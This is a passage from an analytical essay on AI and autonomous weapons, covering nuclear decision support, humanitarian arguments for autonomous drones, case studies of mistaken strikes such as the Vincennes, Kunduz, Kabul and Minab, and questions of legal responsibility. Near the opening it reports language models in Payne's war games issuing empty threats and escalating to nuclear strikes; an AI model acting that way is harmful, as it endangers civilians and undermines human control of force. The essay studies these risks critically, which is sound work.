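AI could also calm a crisis. Panic, anger and wounded pride have helped cause many wars, and software that sorted reports in seconds could leave leaders more time to think. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that combining an AI's analysis with human emotional intelligence could help leaders understand a nuclear-armed rival and avoid a spiral of fear. This is plausible, but it supports building software that informs leaders rather than software that acts before they can.

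Better information may not prevent bad decisions. The models in Payne's war games usually predicted their opponents fairly well, but some of their worst errors came just before a nuclear strike. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but it predicted restraint anyway and lost on that turn.

### Renic on what can't be calculated

The philosopher Neil Renic doubts that more data would solve the problem. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) considers two traditional moral tests for using force: whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success, and how likely a limited strike is to escalate. He argues that these tests are much less suited to AI than they seem, even though both sound like questions about probability.

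Wars aren't similar enough for a program to learn the odds from past cases. For Ukraine, success could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, and each has a different probability. Morale, will and luck also often decide wars, and nobody can measure them well in advance. An AI trained on counts of tanks and aircraft would tend to give more weight to what it could count. American officials made this mistake in Vietnam when they treated enemy body counts as a measure of progress and underestimated North Vietnam's will to fight.

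Renic's deeper objection is that a program can be used to forecast the wrong thing correctly. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, a good program would surely have predicted, correctly, a quick military victory, but the state then collapsed. Someone had to ask what kind of peace the war was meant to achieve, which Renic regards as a moral and political question with no technical answer.

Renic admits that human leaders have a dismal record. They have often overestimated their chances of winning, and in 2022 many Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. Leaders who reject a program's estimate still have to rely on their own, which may be worse. This is a reasonable argument for using the program on narrow questions, such as whether a rival will retaliate within a week, because forecasters can check their answers afterwards and learn from them. It is weaker for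 the decision to go to war, because people disagree about what would count as winning. An "80 per cent chance of success" then looks like a measurement, but it depends on how somebody defined success for the program.

Renic proposes keeping some time to deliberate, even if that is less efficient. A government can usually take that time when it is deciding whether to start a war, but much less easily when missiles may already be on their way.

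### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

Jensen and colleagues, drawing on the Arms Control Association, report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said "in some form" that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan; the other two are Israel and North Korea. These statements are useful, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether a state's launch system keeps humans in control.

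They also cover only the final decision. A president could keep sole authority to launch while software filters the warnings, estimates how likely an attack is and selects the possible responses. A model that often suggests nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal even if it doesn't control any weapons.

One argument for going further and automating retaliation comes from experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which Payne cites. They found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. An enemy might hesitate to attack if no frightened leader could call off the response, but leaders would also be unable to stop a response to a false alarm.

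## Could such weapons save lives?

The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons starts from the fact that people also act on false alarms. Soldiers sometimes kill the wrong people because they are frightened, angry or exhausted. A machine has no such feelings and no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. The alternative is often an unguided shell rather than a careful soldier. Proponents conclude that states should build these weapons if they would kill fewer innocent people.

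The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case that such weapons could save lives. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he expects machines to behave better in battle than soldiers in the same circumstances, though not perfectly. He also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster than a person can, and to record and report crimes by the soldiers around them, which an unarmed robot could also do.

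### What stress does to soldiers

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report from the U.S. Surgeon General's Office, which surveyed American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Mistreatment was nearly twice as common among those with high levels of anger.

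So stress probably makes soldiers behave worse. But the survey doesn't measure how often they kill the wrong person, and it mostly describes people who patrol streets and search houses. A hunting drone would more often replace a gun crew or a drone pilot, who make different kinds of mistakes.

Many civilian deaths also have nothing to do with a soldier losing control. Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians includes genocide, collective punishment and the belief that the killing is useful. Arkin rightly notes that such thinking is alien to AI, but a commander who thinks that way can choose a target profile to match, and the weapon will attack the people who fit it. Arkin's later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), lists the objection that armed forces may not want robots that can refuse an order.

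Human feelings sometimes prevent killing. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War as evidence of how hard it is to train people to fight. Only 15 per cent of them had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have disputed those figures, but if they are even partly right, many soldiers are reluctant to shoot anyone, and some civilians must owe their lives to that reluctance.

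### Four strikes that went wrong

Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

The ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They had also picked up a transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The code may have come from another aircraft, and the ship's main tracking system never linked it to the airliner. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) suggested that one sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed.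 Psychologists call this "scenario fulfillment", and Arkin thinks robots need not be prone to it.

An automatic system might also have shot down the aircraft, even though this looks like Arkin's best case. The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have settled the matter. The aircraft had left an airfield that fighters also used, was heading for the ship and didn't answer warnings. No sensor reading clearly ruled out an F-14, and the ship's Aegis combat system couldn't identify types of aircraft. An automatic system would have had the correct altitude but no better way to identify the aircraft. If its rule was to fire on any unidentified aircraft that kept coming and didn't answer, it would have killed the same 290 people.

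Some of the humans nearby did better. Two men on another American ship, the Sides, thought the aircraft was a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat, partly because it wasn't going to pass close to his ship. On the Vincennes itself, an officer said it might be a commercial airliner.

The attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 is a better candidate for an error that software would have prevented. An American gunship fired on the trauma centre while trying to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. Doctors Without Borders (2016), which ran the centre, reported that the attack killed 42 people, including 14 of its staff. In its official summary, CENTCOM (2016), the American command for the region, blamed human errors, process and equipment failures, and fatigue.

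The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had no access to the list, the Press Herald reported. A weapon that checked its aim point against a stored copy would probably not have fired. But the gunship's targeting system had malfunctioned after the aircraft turned to avoid hostile fire, according to the American Society of International Law, and a weapon with the wrong position could check the wrong place and find nothing on the list. The military responded by loading the list onto its aircraft before takeoff, so that crews could check targets against it and still decide for themselves whether to fire.

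On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), Americans had watched a car for eight hours and wrongly concluded that it was about to be used to attack the airport, where a bombing three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker.

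The main error was in analyzing the intelligence. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, the inspector general, Sami Said, explained that the intelligence was probably sound, but analysts had connected it to the wrong house and car. They then read innocent events as signs of an attack. When someone handed over a computer bag, for example, they remembered that the airport bomber had used one. An autonomous drone given that car as its target would also have destroyed it.

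Video from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound, but the people watching it live "100% did not pick up on the child", Said told reporters, according to CBS News. In daylight, a good person detector could well have found that child, and it could have put a warning on the crew's screen. Said's own proposal needed no software. Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that he wanted someone in the room whose job was to argue that the activity might be harmless.

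The missile strike on the school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 is the clearest case of an error that a machine would also have made. It killed at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). American officials had identified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database. These details come from American media reports that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

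Pentagon investigators also blamed overreliance on AI. Some staff had expected Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to flag outdated intelligence, while Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. This fits the earlier finding that the technology was not at fault, if the software worked as intended and its users expected more of it. An autonomous missile with the same database would have flown to the same school, but software that compared the file with recent images might have prevented the strike. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

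Four notorious strikes can't show how often people make such errors, just as a few drone disasters can't show how often machines do. The strikes do suggest that software could prevent some of these errors, though mostly by warning the people who make the decision.

### The machine that can afford to wait

Arkin's strongest premise is that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to survive. The formula for the threshold, p > C / (B + C), shows the advantage. If a man approaching a checkpoint is a bomber, shooting him saves the soldiers there, so B, the benefit of a correct shot, is large. Suppose B and C, the harm of killing an innocent man, are both 9. The soldiers may then shoot if they are more than 50 per cent sure he is a bomber. If a robot guards the checkpoint instead, with nobody else nearby, B might fall to 1, which would raise the threshold to 90 per cent.

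In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that armies seldom use non-lethal weapons because getting close enough endangers their own soldiers. A robot could take that risk instead. Riesen cites John Canning's idea of a machine that would attack weapons rather than the people holding them, so that a farmer with a rifle would lose the rifle but survive. Riesen accepts that remote-controlled robots could do the same, although they would need a working radio link.

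A machine that is protecting people can't safely wait much longer than a person could. An autonomous weapon on the Vincennes would have had little more time than the captain did, because the ship was full of sailors. The analysts watching Kabul were in no danger themselves, but they believed that people at the airport were. Waiting also helps only if it brings information that could correct the mistake. In Kabul, eight hours of watching made the analysts more confident in a false belief.

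Owners of small attack drones also have little reason to be patient. The battery soon runs down, and a drone that can't return is lost whether or not it strikes. Setting a high threshold for striking therefore gives up possible hits without saving the drone. The quadcopters near Bakhmut could have waited for a clear case, but their makers chose a mode meant to kill everything in view. So a robot can hold fire because it doesn't need to protect itself, but that doesn't necessarily lead its makers or owners to program it that way.

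### Better than what?

In April 2018 the United States submitted *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum that discusses autonomous weapons. The paper lists five ways automation could protect civilians. Munitions could disable themselves if they miss their targets. Software could alert commanders to civilians and predict a strike's effects more accurately. Automated targeting could make weapons more precise, and robots could reduce the need to fire back at once in self-defence. The paper concludes that states should encourage this technology instead of trying to ban or stigmatise it.

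The paper's most striking example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Because people chose the bridge as the target, the example is good evidence for precise guidance but little evidence about letting software choose targets. The same is true of most of the paper's examples of precision. One exception is a bomb whose submunitions detect and attack individual tanks and armoured vehicles.

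The best example in the paper may be an autonomous defensive gun that attacks only projectiles, such as incoming rockets and mortar shells. Shooting them down removes the immediate danger and gives soldiers time to think before they fire back into a neighbourhood.

CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argues that the CCW should focus less on process, such as human control, and more on outcomes, meaning how many unintended strikes a weapon makes. That is the right measure for anyone concerned about civilian deaths, but whether a weapon saves lives depends on what it replaces. The table uses invented figures and assumes that each weapon destroys 100 military targets.

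| Weapon | Civilians killed | Effect of replacing it with the hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided shells | 40 | 30 fewer deaths |
| Hunting drone | 10 | none |
| Piloted drone | 8 | 2 more deaths |
| Piloted drone with software that warns of bystanders | 5 | 5 more deaths |

The hunting drone could accurately be described as 75 per cent safer or as twice as deadly, depending on what it is compared with. The fair comparison is with what the army would otherwise have done. Where jamming grounds piloted drones, that may well be shellfire, and the humanitarian case for the hunting drone is then strongest. But a V2U can fly beyond the range of much artillery, and if the army would otherwise have left a distant village alone, all ten deaths the drone causes there are additional.

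### A duty to build

In a 2013 essay, Arkin suggests that if robots can follow the law of war better than soldiers, there may be a "moral imperative" to use them. Arkin compares this with the campaign group Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities should use precision-guided weapons. Anyone who accepts that view and objects to autonomous weapons only because they make errors should accept Arkin's conclusion once robots can follow the law better than soldiers.

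Arkin thought it would be met "not soon and not easily", and first in narrow situations in wars between states rather than in the counterinsurgencies of the time. He listed obstacles including telling civilians from combatants and recognising people who are out of the fight. Machine perception has improved enormously since 2013, but it can still fail in unfamiliar conditions. Arkin, the best-known defender of these weapons, also supported a moratorium on deployment until they met international standards, which would rule out fielding most of those now in use against people.

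Riesen sets a lower standard. The weapon needs only to match the average performance of systems with a human in the loop, because its other benefits would then be enough to favour it. Riesen doesn't claim that such a weapon exists, only that states should keep researching and developing one and shouldn't ban it yet. Riesen thinks experiments, not philosophical argument, should settle whether software can reliably apply human judgements about surrender or civilian harm.

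That is a reasonable case for research. To justify building weapons, it also needs an assumption about what armies will do if the research produces a flawed one. To take invented figures, suppose a programme has a 60 per cent chance of producing a weapon that saves 100 civilians a year, and a 40 per cent chance of producing a flawed one that the army uses anyway, killing 200 more. On average, the programme causes a net 20 deaths a year. If the army would reliably shelve the flawed weapon, the same programme would save an average of 60 lives a year. Armies at war have a poor record of shelving flawed weapons, and the duty to build depends as much on whether they would do so as on whether the research is likely to succeed.

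A state could also act on the duty without building an autonomous weapon. Detectors that find children in a compound and programs that spot stale intelligence would save lives while people still chose the targets. The duty is a reason to build empowered AI in particular only where no person can take part in the decision in time, or at all.

### Sparing one's own soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that a state fighting a just war shouldn't expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, so it should replace crewed aircraft with remote-controlled drones wherever it can without a significant loss of capability. But he thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override this principle.

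Riesen thinks Strawser reached that conclusion by considering only the risk of death. A pilot in a bunker in Nevada is already about as safe from the enemy as a soldier can be, but may still suffer depression, trauma and guilt. If software chose the targets, fewer young people would have to live with having killed someone by mistake. In Ukraine, both armies hunt drone pilots, so the argument is strong even if only the risk of death counts.

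Riesen adds that spreading guilt is better than concentrating it, just as it is better for 100 people to feel a little pain than for one person to feel 100 times as much. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, designers, testers and regulators share the blame with the commander. One worry is that people who feel less responsible take less care. Riesen replies that this can't affect a machine's behaviour, but it can affect the person who decides where to send the machine. Arkin, although on the same side, warns that killing from a distance already lets soldiers pretend they aren't killing human beings.

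Riesen's argument holds only for just wars, and only if the weapon complies with the law at least as well as the people it replaces. If it complied less well, an army would protect its soldiers by passing the risk to civilians, who never agreed to take it.

### Fewer deaths per strike, more deaths

The American paper points out that a more accurate army can fire fewer weapons to get the same result. Ukraine's experience with autonomous navigation supports this. But an army that needs fewer drones to destroy each target may use the rest to attack more targets, and with autonomous weapons, the supply of trained pilots no longer limits how many it can attack.

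Total deaths equal the number of strikes times the deaths per strike. Suppose piloted drones kill 10 civilians in every 100 strikes and autonomous ones kill 4.

| | Strikes a month | Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | Civilian deaths a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drones | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Autonomous drones, same number of strikes | 1,000 | 4 | 40 |
| Autonomous drones, 2.5 times as many | 2,500 | 4 | 100 |
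| Autonomous drones, 5 times as many | 5,000 | 4 | 200 |

The safer weapon saves lives as long as the number of strikes stays below 10/4, or 2.5, times the original number. Beyond that, more people die in total, even though each strike is less dangerous.

The rate is also unlikely to stay at 4 deaths per 100 strikes. An army attacks its clearest targets first, then more doubtful ones in places with fewer fighters and more families. If the first 1,000 autonomous strikes hit trenches and kill 40 civilians, and another 1,000 hit towns and kill 150, the average is 9.5 deaths per 100 strikes, still below the piloted drones' 10. The army could truthfully say that its new weapon was safer per strike, even though civilian deaths that month had risen from 100 to 190.

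A defender can reply that if the extra strikes replace shelling, deaths from shelling fall, and that if they end a just war sooner, they may save more people than they kill. Both are possible, so the relevant figure is civilian deaths from all weapons over the whole war. Before the CCW's first expert meeting in 2017, robotics companies warned that these weapons would let wars be fought "at a scale greater than ever", according to Lawfare. Outsiders can't yet test that prediction because they can't count the strikes autonomous weapons have made.

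### Wars that cost the attacker few lives

The same arithmetic applies to wars. If a weapon cut civilian deaths in each war by 30 per cent, the gain would disappear once wars became about 43 per cent more frequent. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, quoted by Riesen, predict that when fewer soldiers come home dead or traumatised, military operations will escape democratic control and governments will use force illegally more often.

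Riesen answers first that the objection applies equally to remote-controlled drones, and to some degree to any technology that makes fighting safer. Second, he argues that how much making war safer also makes it more frequent is an empirical question, and that critics should give some reason to think autonomous weapons will be different. The first answer works against someone who approves of remote-controlled drones, as Strawser does, but for anyone else it only extends the worry to drones and other such technologies.

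History offers some support for the worry. In 2011 the Obama administration maintained that American operations in Libya could continue without a vote in Congress, partly because they used no ground troops and put few Americans in danger. The United States also conducted a long drone campaign in Pakistan, where a comparable campaign with soldiers would have been very hard to sustain. Neither case involved autonomous weapons, and no one can know what the government would have done in either case without a way to fight that put few Americans at risk. But Russia has lost enormous numbers of soldiers in its invasion of Ukraine, so a government that cares little about casualties may be willing to start a war even without weapons that keep its soldiers out of danger.

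How many of its soldiers' lives a state would save with autonomous weapons depends on what weapons it already has. For a strike on a distant country that can't jam its drones, the United States would save few American lives by replacing the drones' remote pilots. It would save far more in a ground war, where machines could replace infantry, but soldiers' deaths in such wars have been one of the stronger restraints on elected governments. Some uses of force would be welcome, such as stopping a massacre that no government will risk its soldiers to stop, but leaders could use the same weapons for unwelcome ones too.

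*Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would restrict all lethal weapons, and any others that could seriously endanger peace, but would allow full autonomy in some defensive systems that target equipment. The exception makes sense as far as peace is concerned, because a gun that shoots down rockets mainly reduces the harm an attack does, though it could still embolden a government that no longer fears retaliation.

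## Who is responsible when the weapon kills the wrong people?

Even a weapon that saves lives overall will sometimes kill the wrong person. When a soldier does that, investigators can question the soldier and decide whether to lay blame. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that when software selects the target, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

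### Sparrow's argument

The idea first arose about civilian machines, in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer's manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own camera which ground is safe, then drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer's code worked as intended. Because such machines learn by trial and error, they will make some mistakes even if everyone involved did their job well.

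The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned or misidentified anyone. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. The argument runs:

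1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't fairly bear it, because they can neither control nor predict what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses.
3. The commander can't fairly bear it, because orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
4. The machine can't bear it, because nobody can punish a machine.
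5. So nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths such a weapon causes, and using it in war is wrong.

Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Punishing the machine only makes sense if it can suffer in a way that people take seriously. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

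Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but can't be held responsible for what they do.

Sparrow conceded that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery, and that an officer who fires a shell is responsible if it lands in the wrong place. The drones in Ukraine are much more sophisticated than a shell, but they match camera images to a target profile and have no goals of their own. Sparrow's original argument therefore concerns a more sophisticated weapon than any known to have killed someone. Matthias's argument requires only a machine whose behavior its makers can't predict, so it comes closer to describing today's drones, but it depends on machines that learn during use. If engineers freeze a drone's software before launch, they can at least measure how often it makes mistakes in the conditions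 they test.

### Blame for taking the risk

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that child soldiers create a responsibility gap. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and made them fight, and its leader, Joseph Kony, is plainly responsible for the people they killed. It is negligent to give a lethal task to someone who isn't competent to do it, even if they are nearly competent. A general who sends out a nearly autonomous robot is negligent in the same way.

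Simpson and Müller accept a narrower gap, which they explain with a bridge. The driver is to blame if a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge marked for five tons, and the engineer is to blame if the bridge fails because its concrete contains too much sand. But if the bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, nobody may be to blame, because making every bridge strong enough for such floods would waste money. They call the required reliability the "tolerance level". For an autonomous weapon, it might allow one civilian death for every 100 combatants killed. Officials who failed to regulate the weapon, engineers who built it badly and commanders who used it outside its limits would all be to blame, but nobody would be if everyone had done their job and a civilian still died.

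Simpson and Müller argue that a just war doesn't need someone to blame for every wrongful death. They ask whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. It must put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and at as little risk as the technology allows.

One objection is that the attacker's soldiers become safe while the enemy's civilians still face danger. Simpson and Müller answer by imagining a population of 20 million people, each with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, or 40 expected deaths. A policy that removed the risk for half of them and cut it to 1 in a million for the rest would reduce expected deaths to 10. The benefit would be unequal, but everyone would be safer. Another policy might reduce expected deaths to 11 by making 19 million people much safer and one million people five times more likely to die. That would be unfair to the million, even though it would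 save lives overall.

This defence is convincing when a weapon's error rate is known and somebody enforces its limits. There is no evidence of either for the drones used in Ukraine. An army that sends them into a town is more like an official who opens an untested bridge and would be to blame if it fell.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) agrees with Sparrow that responsibility requires control, but argues that commanders have some control even when the weapon selects the target. Himmelreich says commanders control an outcome if it would happen in all similar situations where they gave the order and in none where they didn't. A commander who sends a drone to hunt over a region doesn't control whether it bombs a particular truck, because it could easily have bombed another, but does control whether people in the region face the risk of being bombed. Himmelreich compares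 this to a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives, and who is clearly responsible despite not controlling which one dies.

Unlike the killer, the commander may hope that no civilian gets hurt. Himmelreich therefore adds the example of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers on a risky mission to save a climber, in which the climber and one ranger die. The leader must explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if it was negligent or reckless. This reply is right that whoever decided to launch the weapon must answer for the strike. But it doesn't show that anyone is to blame when a careful commander's drone kills a child because of a fault that nobody could have foreseen.

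In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) argues that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the deaths are simply an accident, as they would be if any other equipment failed unforeseeably. If the weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility, and people would also have to consider whether it has rights. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people behind it, to the extent that they knew or should have known what it might do. Robillard adds that talk of a responsibility gap is dangerous because it gives designers and commanders a reason not to examine their own conduct.

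This is a good answer to the claim that today's drones break the ordinary rules of responsibility. But a reader commenting on Robillard's essay points out that so many people may have contributed to a strike that, in practice, nobody can work out how much each is to blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow's premise about punishing machines, but no existing drone is a plausible candidate for punishment.

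Perhaps a group, such as an army or a company, could be to blame even if none of its members is. The philosopher Isaac Taylor found this idea of limited use, because many cases don't fit the existing theories of group responsibility and blaming a group may not provide what people wanted from blaming a person. Wood (2024) replies that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon. Miller (2025) uses "collective responsibility" in a more practical sense, to mean that several individuals share responsibility, which would help an inquiry identify whom to question. They include the commanders and politicians who knew, or should have known, that the weapon was unpredictable, and any designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information.

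The replies therefore close most of Sparrow's responsibility gap for existing weapons. The gap remains only for deaths that nobody could reasonably have prevented, and ordinary weapons also cause such deaths.

### What the state owes

The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. It is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Additional Protocol I requires a warring party that breaks the rules to pay compensation "if the case demands". A claimant generally doesn't have to prove what any officer intended. The state is responsible even if software chose the target, because its forces launched the weapon.

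By this route, Russia would be responsible for the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia. If its forces attacked a civilian petrol station, or failed to take feasible precautions to protect people nearby, Russia broke the law. The UN General Assembly also declared in 2022 that Russia must make reparation for the damage its invasion causes. That would cover these deaths even if the strike had followed the law of war.

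The problem is getting Russia to pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and Russia can veto enforcement by the UN Security Council. Ukrainians can file claims, including for the death of a close relative, with a Register of Damage that the Council of Europe set up in 2023. But the register only records claims and can't pay them.

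The law of state responsibility also has a gap. An attacker who takes every feasible precaution and makes a reasonable mistake hasn't broken the law of war, so that law gives the victim's family no right to compensation. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate humanitarian law without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposed that the state should then be liable for a "war tort", a civil wrong for which it would have to pay the victims. A later article extended the proposal to lawful attacks that harm civilians.

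Under the broader version, the families in Zaporizhzhia would need to prove only that a Russian weapon killed their relatives, not why it hit a wall. Simpson and Müller's theory allows this, since they think a drug company may owe compensation for a side effect even if it was right to sell the drug. War torts would also give states a financial reason to reduce errors. But Russia would be no more willing to pay under the new rule, and a rich state might treat compensation as an acceptable price for killing civilians.

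Accepting liability could also be a condition of using the weapon. *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021) suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has arranged to take on the liability. No current weapon can function as a moral agent, so a state would have to accept liability before launching one.

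### Intent and recklessness

Criminal law punishes individuals, and guilt for a serious crime usually depends on what the person intended. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted that phrase to mean that the consequence must be virtually certain.

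Recklessness is a lower standard. Reckless people knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk, while negligent people fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes a farmer for a fighter in one strike out of ten, and a commander who knows this sends it to a village anyway. The commander doesn't want to kill a farmer and expects this strike not to. If a farmer dies, the commander may have been reckless, but didn't intend the death under Article 30. People who misuse autonomous weapons will probably often act like this commander, risking civilians' lives without choosing particular victims.

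Repeated launches make the legal question harder. If the commander sends 50 such drones and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one kills a farmer is 99.5 per cent. A wrongful death is then virtually certain across the 50 launches, but not in any particular strike. A court would have to decide whether to judge the launches together or one by one. It would also have to decide whether the commander directed an attack at civilians, as the main war crime requires, or directed attacks at fighters and accepted that some would go wrong.

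In a 2021 article on the war crime of attacking civilians, the international criminal lawyer Marta Bo examined whether the intent required for that crime can include recklessness or *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept that means foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it. The answer partly depends on the court. In the *Galić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, but not negligently. The commander with the unreliable drone would therefore be more likely to be convicted under that standard than at the ICC.

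National courts can use other rules, and IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might help. Extending the ICC's rules to recklessness would close much of the gap in criminal law. The main argument against this is that soldiers often have to take risks with little time to think, but that excuse is weaker for a commander who had hours to read a drone's test results.

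The reported facts of the Zaporizhzhia attack make it easier to prosecute than Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) suggests in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. He uses the attack to illustrate the problem of intent, asking "Who intended those deaths?" and arguing that the operators selected a category of target, not a victim. But the operators reportedly programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, and intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime whether or not anyone dies. A prosecutor would need to prove that the operators meant to attack the station and knew it was civilian. It would hardly matter that software was going to choose the propane tank. In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders on the same kind of charge, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network.

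If the station supplied fuel to Ukrainian forces, it might have been a lawful target. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the attackers knew the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. In either case, a trial would need defendants, and Russia doesn't hand over suspects to the court.

The V2U strike on Velykyi Burluk would be harder to prosecute if the software, rather than a person, chose the market as the target. Prosecutors would then have to find evidence of intent in the target profile or in the decision to launch the drones over a village.

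### Superiors and manufacturers

A commander who orders a war crime is directly guilty of it. The doctrine of command responsibility covers commanders who fail to stop crimes by their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if they had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the forces' crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

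Under command responsibility, prosecutors can show that a superior should have known of a crime, which is easier than proving intent. But a human subordinate must have committed that crime. A drone isn't a subordinate in the legal sense, and it can't commit a crime because it has no guilty mind. If the operators in Zaporizhzhia knowingly attacked a civilian petrol station, superiors who should have known and did nothing could be guilty too. Repeated test attacks on petrol pumps and propane tanks would make it hard for those superiors to claim ignorance. But if the operators honestly believed the station was a military target, they may have committed no crime, in which case command responsibility wouldn't apply.

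Armed forces can hold their own officers to a stricter standard. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who loses command of a ship after a negligent collision, despite having been asleep when it happened. An army could apply a similar rule to officers who authorise autonomous weapons, and it would not have to wait for new international law to do so. Losing a command is a much lighter penalty than prison, so it is fairer to impose without proof of intent.

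Victims have little chance of making manufacturers pay. The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, says the American military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but a person the system wrongly targeted has "no real legal recourse". Relatives of the passengers killed by the Vincennes in 1988 sued both the United States and companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, mainly because the law bars claims arising from combat. The manufacturers paid nothing, but in 1996 the US government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

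In the Zaporizhzhia case, Nvidia's connection to the deaths is weak, because it made only the general-purpose computer and doesn't sell it in Russia. The people who trained the software to attack propane tanks are much more closely involved. They could be guilty of assisting a war crime, but an ICC prosecutor would have to show that their purpose was to help commit it.

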